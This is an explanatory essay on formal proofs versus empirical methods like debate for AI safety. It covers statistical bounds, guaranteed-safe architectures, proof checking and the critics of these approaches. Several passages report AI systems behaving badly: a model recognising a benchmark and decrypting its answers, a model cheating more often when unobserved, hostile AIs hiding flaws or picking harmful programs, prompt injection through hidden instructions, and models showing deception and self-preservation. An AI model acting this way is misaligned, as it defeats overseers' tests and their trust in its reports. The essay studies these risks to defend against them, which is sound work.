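# Formal guarantees and empirical methods such as debate in AI safety, and when to use both

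## What a formal guarantee is and what an empirical method is

In AI safety, a formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. An empirical method is a way of checking or steering a system, and people learn how reliable the method is only by trying it. Software engineers have used both for decades. They test nearly everything and also formally verify a few programs, which means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that the program does what its specification requires. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that people have verified, but adds that most industrial engineers don't use the technique, even those working on medical devices and aircraft.

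The AI systems that cause most concern are neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing line by line. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a network is in principle a good subject for proof, because mathematics and code specify it completely. But a network may have trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns from messy data, so researchers can predict little about its behavior from theory and mostly rely on reproducible experiments instead.

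### The claim in three steps

A common argument in AI safety is that a proof of safety would be better than any test, but nobody can supply one for the systems companies now build, so developers must use methods that work without one, such as debate. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner.

These steps have different supporters. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro accept the first step. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they write that debugging and evaluations can prove that problems are present but never that they are absent. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark contrasts "persuading some judge", which is what a debate is designed to do, with a proof that the laws of physics rule the harm out. Both men also signed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a longer statement of the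 position, which argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. But none of them accepts the second step. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a powerful AI to find the proofs, which people would then check with a short program.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute writes that full formal verification "may be too hard to realistically achieve". *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by an advocate of formal methods, calls a 2024 attempt by Gross and colleagues to prove things about neural networks roughly a negative result, and the last real chance to verify such networks soon enough to matter. Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois disagrees. In the abstract of a talk announced in *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026), Singh writes that the perception that verification cannot scale has pushed developers towards benchmarks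 and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and offers more efficient verification methods for the largest models.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) come closest to making the whole argument. They grant that some approaches could give more robust theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, because they think it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit the way companies already train models. Their argument rests on a weaker premise than "no proof is possible", and it would no longer hold if proofs became practical soon enough.

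UK AISI's debate team thinks that experiments on current models may be too weak on their own, so it also wants theorems about what debate training achieves given enough data, time and computing power. Such theorems do not yet cover the methods in use. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that methods like debate work at scale. Debate is therefore an empirical method for now.

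The three steps don't settle whether developers should stop using debate and testing once they have a proof. If the lack of a proof was the only reason for using debate, that reason disappears when somebody finds one. But there may be other reasons, such as that trials can expose a mistake in the proof's assumptions. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) leans towards replacement. It wants mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment, "rather than testing for safety problems post implementation". UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out a research agenda that calls for formal guarantees and empirical observations together. Tegmark and Omohundro call evaluations necessary but not sufficient. Strictly, this means only that a safe system would pass them, so someone who trusted the proof could accept this and still see no point in running them.

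### The terms, applied to one software patch

This section uses an example from *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026). An AI coding agent finds a security flaw, writes a patch and prepares a pull request, which is a proposal to change the shared code. A human reviewer must approve it. In this section's version of the example, the flaw is in a program that opens image files. A file with an overlong header makes the program write past the end of a block of memory, which an attacker can use to run their own code.

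A *specification* states precisely what a system must or must not do. For the patch, it might be that the program never writes outside its block of memory, whatever file it opens. This is not enough, because a patch that made the program refuse every file would satisfy it. The specification must also require that the program still opens all valid images as before.

A proof about a system's real effects relies on a *world model*, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related example, in which AI translates code from one language to another. Their world model for it consists of the constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. That may be enough for the image program. But if the requirement were that no customer's pictures ever leak, the model would also have to describe the servers, the network and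 the employees who hold passwords.

A *verifier* is the program or procedure that checks whether a proof holds. It is usually part of a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Isabelle in which people (and now AIs) write proofs that the machine checks step by step. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and *Provably safe systems* puts the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of code. It concludes that people need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way of overseeing AI, describes the remaining human job as making sure that the formal statement is the theorem people meant. In the patch example, this is when someone notices the missing second clause.

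The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean: the specification, the world model, the checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the hardware. Dykstra recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration four decades ago that a doctored compiler can plant a back door in a program with clean source code. A perfect proof about the patch's source code would not reveal the back door. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* observes that several AI safety proposals now depend on the proof checker Lean, so a bug that let it accept a false theorem would damage all of them.

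Shah and colleagues define a *safety case* as a step-by-step argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification and expert judgement as types of evidence, and treats the value of a proof as depending partly on how well the verified model matches the system in use. A safety case for the coding agent might combine proofs about its patches with test results, limits on which code it may touch, and the reviewer's approval.

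Proving something about the patch is very different from proving something about the agent. The patch is ordinary code, which engineers have known how to prove things about for decades, though it takes considerable effort. The agent is a neural network, and the negative result in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* concerns neural networks. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a guarantee on the output alone, even if the AI that produced it remains uninterpretable. So a proof may be available for a patch but not for the agent that wrote it. A company that relied on proved patches would still have no proof about the agent's other behaviour, such as which flaws it reports.

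In logic, a decision procedure is an algorithm that always finishes and correctly answers every yes-or-no question of a certain kind. Filling in a truth table, for example, settles whether any formula of propositional logic is always true. Here, the phrase *empirical decision procedure* means something weaker in AI safety. It is a way of deciding whether to accept an AI's answer or action, and people know how reliable it is from trials, not from proof. Two AIs might debate in front of the reviewer whether the patch is safe to merge. The debate ends in a yes or a no, but nothing ensures that the answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, says that whether it works in practice depends on empirical questions about people and the tasks.

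### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Assurance comes in three strengths. The strongest is a proof that covers every input. The next is a statistical bound, which is an upper limit on how often a system fails on inputs from a known distribution, meaning cases that occur in known proportions. The weakest is a record of tests showing that people tried many things and that the failures they found no longer occur.

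Test results can't establish a failure rate, because the testers chose the inputs and nobody knows how those relate to later inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Fuzzing, which means testing software with very many random inputs, covers far more of the image program than a handful of hand-made files would. But it shows only how the program handles the fuzzer's files, and an attacker's file may not resemble any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on an eleven-level scale, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and fuzzing at levels 4 and 5. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong, where the verifier gives a definite limit on what remains unchecked or on the probability of failure.

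A statistical bound takes more discipline than a record of tests. Suppose the company draws 3,000 flaws at random from the kind its software really has, lets the agent patch each one, and asks experts to examine every patch. They find nothing wrong. Write *p* for the agent's true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of 3,000 good patches in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

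(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

With a failure rate above 0.1%, a clean run of this length would happen less than one time in twenty. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

An agent that failed at that rate would still submit about 1,000 bad patches in a million. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one bad patch can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that debate training might suffice in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable. In high-stakes settings, the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean trials, each requiring an expert's time. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* treats detecting risks too rare to observe directly as a separate research problem.

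The same arithmetic applies to an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper says that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, so the test supports the claim with 63% confidence, which is enough to justify "probably". Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. The paper adds that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

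The bound on the coding agent has similar conditions. It counts only the bad patches that the experts recognised as bad, which is a serious limit if the agent is a better programmer than they are. The 3,000 flaws must be independent, which they are not if most come from the same few files. The agent must also behave in use as it did in the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

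The bound also gives no protection against someone who chooses the inputs. Dykstra points out that anyone who can influence what an agent reads can steer it, for example with instructions hidden in a document. If one bug report in ten million would make the agent insert a back door, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker needs to find only one such report. The agent itself could also be the attacker. UK AISI notes that learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, while the worst case for safety is an advanced AI that controls where they fall. If a thousand patches in a million are bad, the failure rate is 0.1% whether they are scattered, which might be a nuisance, or all in the code that checks passwords, which would be a disaster.

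A proof about the patched image program involves no failure rate or distribution of inputs. If the theorem covers every file, it covers even those an attacker has carefully designed. It doesn't cover anything missing from the specification or the world model. The patched program could satisfy both clauses and still copy each picture to a public folder, because neither clause forbids it.

Errors in the world model can even be quantified. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. In the real world, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If *ε* is one in ten thousand and there are 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The true probability could be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof doesn't guarantee more than the lower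 bound. The company would also have to estimate *ε*, most likely by comparing the model's predictions with what happens over some number of trials.

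## The view that powerful AI needs proofs, not tests

A statistical bound like the one from 3,000 clean trials is valid only if nobody picks inputs to cause a failure and the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. People who want proofs for powerful AI expect both conditions to fail. Tegmark and Omohundro make this case in *Provably safe systems*, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design based on it. RESI (2026) uses the history of cryptography to argue for a similar position.

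### Searching for the untested case

Tests cannot show that a program has no faults, but they are good enough for most software, because users mostly send ordinary inputs and engineers can fix the faults that turn up. But an attacker looks for an input that nobody tried. Suppose a login program has a back door that opens for one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion different numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all, while the attacker who planted the number needs one attempt. Neural networks can have back doors too, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on some that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

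Tegmark and Omohundro expect every advanced AI to be able to hack systems at least as well as the best human hackers, so they want defences that would hold against any attacker. They think the usual way of making models behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fails this standard. It trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, which makes bad answers rarer. But they cite a result that any process that reduces bad behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts.

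Their argument that only a proof is enough relies on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his more famous incompleteness theorems). The theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms (roughly, every possible situation that fits them) can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in some situation that fits the axioms. Computers have only finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to make the system fail. They add that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and that a malicious one would then exploit it.

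For a finite machine with a complete mathematical description, this doesn't even need Gödel, because one could in principle list every state and every input. If the list contained no violations, it would itself be a proof that there are none. But this argument only covers systems for which no proof exists. In practice, people usually know only that nobody has found a proof, and the system might still be perfectly safe. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, so nobody could write out the list, and there might not be a much shorter proof. An attacker has a similar problem, since a violation among that many states might be as hard to find as a proof.

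Tegmark and Omohundro also have a better argument, about what people can know. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people have very good reason to think is safe. Without a proof, people have to rely on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. But no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. The argument applies to any system without a known proof of safety, even if the system is safe.

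The same worry arises if the AI under test is the adversary and behaves well only when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. A system hiding bad behaviour would do better in evaluations, so this finding shows that the scores are inaccurate, not that the models are deceptive. A small outside experiment did find better behaviour when the model was told of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that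 the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, a result peralice calls tentative.

### The precedent of cryptography

Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded RESI. Goldwasser won a Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Vaikuntanathan is a cryptographer, and Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start the institute. The founders point out that cryptographers used to invent an encryption scheme, see it broken, and patch it. This changed when researchers defined precisely what security meant and invented schemes that met the definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. Those schemes have withstood decades of attack and an enormous growth in computing power.

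RESI aims to do the same for AI safety. It seeks precise definitions of safety goals, mechanisms that achieve them, and proofs that some goals are impossible, so that researchers know when to reformulate a problem. It also plans to study composition, or whether a guarantee for one part still holds when that part is combined with other models, tools and people.

Guarantees in cryptography are mostly weaker than the "provably impossible" of Tegmark and Omohundro. A security proof for a public-key scheme typically shows that anyone who could break it could also efficiently solve some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. Cryptographers generally have no proof that the problem is hard, and they rely on the empirical evidence that many capable people have tried to solve it and failed. So cryptography is a good precedent for adding proofs, but not for giving up on attempts to break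 systems. RESI calls testing crucial for finding failures, describes its work as a complement to evaluation, and intends to test promising designs in real systems.

Dalrymple and colleagues draw a similar lesson from bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory makes things safer. But nobody proved that the later bridges would stand, and we know how much safer they are from counting collapses. The comparison also reveals little about adversaries, because natural forces don't target a bridge's weakest joint.

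Not all the mathematicians now moving into AI safety hold this view. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute that September. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says he wants to bring in mathematicians because nobody has the right ideas yet and mathematicians are comfortable working on problems without known answers. That is a reason to do more theory, but it leaves open whether the theory will produce proofs of safety.

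### The guaranteed-safe architecture

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with three components: a world model, a specification and a verifier. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build it. The verifier tries to show that the AI, or an output it proposes, meets the specification if the world model is right. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate for others to audit, which records the proof or the calculation that puts an upper limit on the probability of failure.

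Without a world model, a verifier can only prove how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a medical AI never recommends more than a certain dose. To prove that no patient comes to harm, it also needs a model of how doses affect patients. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification and, where it must simplify, to err towards including too many possibilities. They also want the specification to reflect how much risk society will accept, and think people should ideally decide this level by collective deliberation.

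One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Suppose its AI proposes to overtake a cyclist. (The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.) The specification requires the car to stay at least 1 metre from the cyclist. The AI plans to leave a gap of 2 metres, and once the car commits to overtaking, it needs two seconds to get clear.

Nobody can predict what the cyclist will do in those two seconds, so the world model has to cover what the cyclist might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one. Here, the set might contain every path on which the cyclist drifts sideways at no more than 0.4 metres per second. The model also includes the car's own inaccuracy of at most 0.1 metres.

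The verifier works out the worst case. The cyclist drifts towards the car for the full two seconds and the car is as far off its line as it can be, so the gap shrinks to

2 − (0.4 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.1 metres.

This is more than 1 metre, so the plan meets the specification. The certificate contains the plan, the assumptions and the calculation. The car's control software checks it and allows the car to overtake. The one-line calculation covers infinitely many paths, whereas a simulator could test only some of them.

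If the world model allowed a drift of 0.6 metres per second, the gap could fall to 0.7 metres. The verifier would not issue a certificate, so the car would stay behind the cyclist. Overtaking would usually have been fine, because most cyclists ride fairly straight. This is a general drawback of the approach, since the system must reject safe actions if the verifier cannot show that they are safe.

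The certificate is also valid only while its assumptions hold. The paper therefore adds monitors that watch for signs that the world model is about to stop matching reality. If the cyclist starts to swerve sharply, a backup system takes over. It uses a smaller set of core safety rules and a world model with weaker assumptions, and it might simply brake.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on the strongest possible version of each component. They grade all three by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

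| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 0: none, so that assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
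| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 8: a search of possible inputs with a known limit on what remains unchecked | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The overtaking example would be at about level 3 for the world model, if experts had audited the limits on the cyclist, and level 3 for the specification. Its verifier would be at level 10 because anyone can follow the arithmetic. A system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

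Debate scores low on these scales. Level 1 for specifications is a pool of human judges who assess safety by their intuitions and preferences, and level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. A debate about whether the car may overtake would be level 1 with a human judge and probably level 2 with an AI judge. But the scales measure how much safety a component would give if it were built, not how likely anyone is to build it. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, and critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model for an AI that affects whole societies.

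The paper suggests several ways to build world models. Engineers can write them by hand for controlled settings. For messier ones, language models could write them as programs that people can read, or a neural network could learn how well each of many possible theories fits the data. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

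### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

Most useful proofs would be far longer than the one for the cyclist. Proving something about an entire operating system is too much work for people to do routinely, so Tegmark and Omohundro expect AIs to write such proofs. Since they also expect some AIs to be hostile, they need a reason to trust a proof written by an AI.

Their reason is that checking a formal proof is mechanical. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules, and a checker verifies this by comparing symbols. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they explain it, whereas the judge in a debate has to decide which debater to believe. If a hostile AI tried to hide a security flaw, its proof would have to include at least one statement that doesn't follow, and the checker would reject the proof at that line.

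Checking a proof is also quick. The running time of the checker for the proof language Metamath grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially. Tegmark and Omohundro note that splitting a proof into parts makes the search much shorter. A proof that is a string of 40 zeros and ones has about 1.1 trillion candidates, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20, there are only about 2 million to try. They expect AIs to be good at finding such splits, as human programmers already are when they divide a large program into small functions.

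The idea of attaching a proof to a program goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code. Before running a program, the computer checks the attached proof that the program follows the computer's rules. Necula used this for fairly simple properties. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to everything dangerous, with tamper-resistant hardware that won't operate without a valid proof. They discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof that the next step was safe, so the plan could fail at any of these points. AI may write the programs and the proofs, but people control the specification, with AI help, and no AI may write the proof checker.

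Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy this way won't be neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover how to do a task, and then an AI would rewrite what they had learned as ordinary code. They think the code could perform just as well, because the strength of neural networks lies in how well they learn, not how they run afterwards. This claim is much bolder than the one about checking proofs, and they call it controversial themselves. They also concede that an AI might need to be as intelligent as a human before it could put everything it knows into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late.

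Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest making the AI that writes the proofs less dangerous by training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only by sending statements to a proof assistant. It would know very little about the outside world, which would limit its ability to seek power there. If this failed, the checker would still reject invalid proofs, but it wouldn't protect people from a bad specification. A hostile AI could search the programs that provably meet the specification and choose one that causes harm the specification doesn't rule out.

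### Guarantees from how a system is trained

Another approach is to train an AI in a way that makes it very unlikely to become hostile, and to prove something about the training. Its main proponent is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. His nonprofit, LawZero (2025), said it launched because of evidence that leading models were developing dangerous behaviours such as deception and self-preservation.

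Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, blame such behaviours on training. A model that learns to imitate human text may pick up human drives, and a model rewarded for its effect on human raters learns to influence people. They propose a Predictor trained in neither way. Given a statement such as "this compound damages the liver", it returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from fixed initial beliefs and fixed data by the rules of probability. They call a Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior. An honest Predictor may be wrong because its data are poor, but it doesn't adjust its answers to influence what happens.

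Two features of the training are meant to achieve this. Before training, a separate process labels the data to distinguish statements like "someone claimed that the compound is harmless" from statements like "the compound is harmless". The Predictor then treats what people write as evidence to explain rather than text to imitate. Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, which is what Bengio and colleagues mean by "disinterested". The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its answers.

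They define this disinterest as a mathematical symmetry, in which swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand makes no difference. In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. A Predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must have a mirror-image pull towards −5. The symmetry doesn't exclude all steering, because the Predictor could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry. They don't expect a half-trained Predictor to have it, and require only that the training process treats mirror-image Predictors alike.

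The system also has a guardrail. Designers name a harmful event, such as the AI escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of that event, compared with giving no answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).) If the rise reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the event by more than a second threshold. Since the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a dangerous Predictor must underestimate the harm, usually by a large factor.

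The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

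probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most *C* × *R*, and the overall probability is a weighted average over the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability. This is a conditional guarantee, meaning a theorem about a method that holds only under assumptions nobody has proved. It is useful only if *C* and *R* are both small enough, which the paper argues informally.

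The argument about *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harmful event is severe harm to 100 users. They suppose that this takes 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made them all would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

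They say this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be much larger. The same parameters produce all of a network's answers, so a network that overlooks a kind of harm in one conversation will probably overlook it in the next. If one misconception caused all 10,000 mistakes, and one Predictor in a hundred had it, the share would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues reply that broad errors tend to move a Predictor to a different loss band. This helps less than it might seem to, because *R* is the largest share in *any* band, including the bad ones. For a real design, the share could be anywhere between these extremes, and the paper doesn't calculate it for any specific case.

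The argument about *C* is that training does not select for dangerous Predictors if nothing in it rewards consequences. It might still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a Predictor accurate also tends to make it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues think this effect is unlikely to be large, but the theorem assumes that it is limited.

They also acknowledge that the theorem leaves much uncovered. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimate, not by what really happens, so it gives no protection if the data are too limited to reveal a hazard. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse of a sound Predictor, queries crafted by attackers, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The paper sets requirements for labeling the data but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. The Predictor might also hold beliefs that it cannot express in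 words, a problem the paper only partly solves.

In practice, nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and having red teams look for dangerous ones in each band. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that *R* is small. If the teams found none, the claim could still be false, and confirming it would take either a better theoretical argument or carefully calibrated sampling from the bands.

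## The view that proofs cannot cover what matters

The theorem by Bengio and colleagues bounds the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the harm that occurs. Critics of formal verification think every proof about an AI's real effects has a similar gap, and that nobody can close it for the worst dangers. Andrew Dickson made this case in a 2024 essay, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar one in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on random inputs, and says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates over-claim. Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro have replied to both critics. Ammann wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others.

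### Models of bodies, drones and people

Dickson points out that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could guarantee that the program wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

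Biology is much harder to model than a landing. *Provably safe systems* proposes that, for DNA synthesis, AI would produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson thinks that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

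A simulation also requires data on the body's initial state. Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring those facts from data and allowing generously for uncertainty.

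Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. It would check a cryptographic signature on each sequence, and its hardware would erase its keys if anyone tampered with it. This is far easier to prove because the proof needs no model of the human body. But it is much narrower than what the 2023 paper proposes, so the critics read the paper fairly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another version, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That would let a new pathogen through. A list of approved sequences would block new pathogens, but it would also block every new experiment until the board approved it. In both designs, the proof covers the machine, and people still have to judge the biology from experiments.

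Ammann defends something more ambitious. In her view, a world model of biology, like the one of the cyclist, only has to allow for whatever happens and needn't predict it exactly. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a frictionless spring. Its kinetic and potential energy always add up to the same total *E*, so

½*mv*² + ½*kx*² = *E*, and therefore |*x*| ≤ √(2*E*/*k*),

where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *x* the distance from the resting position and *k* the stiffness of the spring. If *E* is at most 1 joule and *k* is 2 newtons per metre, the weight never gets more than 1 metre from its resting position, however long it swings. Nobody has to simulate the motion or know exactly where it started.

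Ammann applies this idea to viruses. A computer would model how each protein encoded by the virus interacts, within a tiny patch of membrane, with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair of proteins could let the virus into a cell, the virus couldn't infect anyone. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that it is beyond current abilities. It would also miss one of Dickson's examples, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to put a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

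Drones are an easier case. Researchers have verified part of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, assuming that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. A similar proof could show that a drone will stay away from a building if its motors work and the wind stays within set limits. It couldn't show that the drone will never hurt anyone, because that depends on who is below and what the drone carries.

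No known law describes human minds the way conservation of energy describes physical systems. Ammann accepts that her approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or anything else that depends on what individual people do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people may not be able to read the AI's own model. A verifier must also cover every way an attack could succeed, whereas an attacker needs to foresee only one.

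For now, the critics are right that proofs cannot cover bodies and societies, though the advocates are right that they can cover devices with a narrow job. Red teams could test the claim about devices by trying to get an unapproved sequence out of a synthesizer built to Omohundro's design. Ammann's protein test, if someone manages to build it, could be run on viruses whose effects doctors already know. If even one infectious virus passed, the model would be missing something important.

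### Writing down "harm"

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone has to define which outcomes count as harm. Dickson's example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developers can't know whether its answer will end up in a private email or a political speech.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede most of this. They consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, and note that people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. Developers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but one that works in ordinary cases may fail once an AI optimises for it. For example, a medical chatbot that must not increase the number of its users who go to hospital could comply by persuading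 seriously ill people to stay at home.

Ammann's main reply is that the specification can list states the system must avoid instead of defining harm, and that it can be stricter than necessary. She describes a design with two controllers, an advanced one that nobody fully understands and a simple backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over and rescue the system.

Suppose a drone must not cross a fence. Its top speed is 10 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the system decides every half second and looks two decisions ahead, the drone could travel another 10 metres in that second. The advanced controller may keep flying towards the fence only while the drone is more than 20 metres away. The proof works without a definition of harm, but it does not limit what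 the drone does on its own side of the fence.

This works well when the requirement concerns the system itself, as with the image program and its block of memory. It is much harder to specify that a program will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests, because the specification would have to cover every way any other system might break. A specification of harm to people would likewise have to cover every way a person might be harmed.

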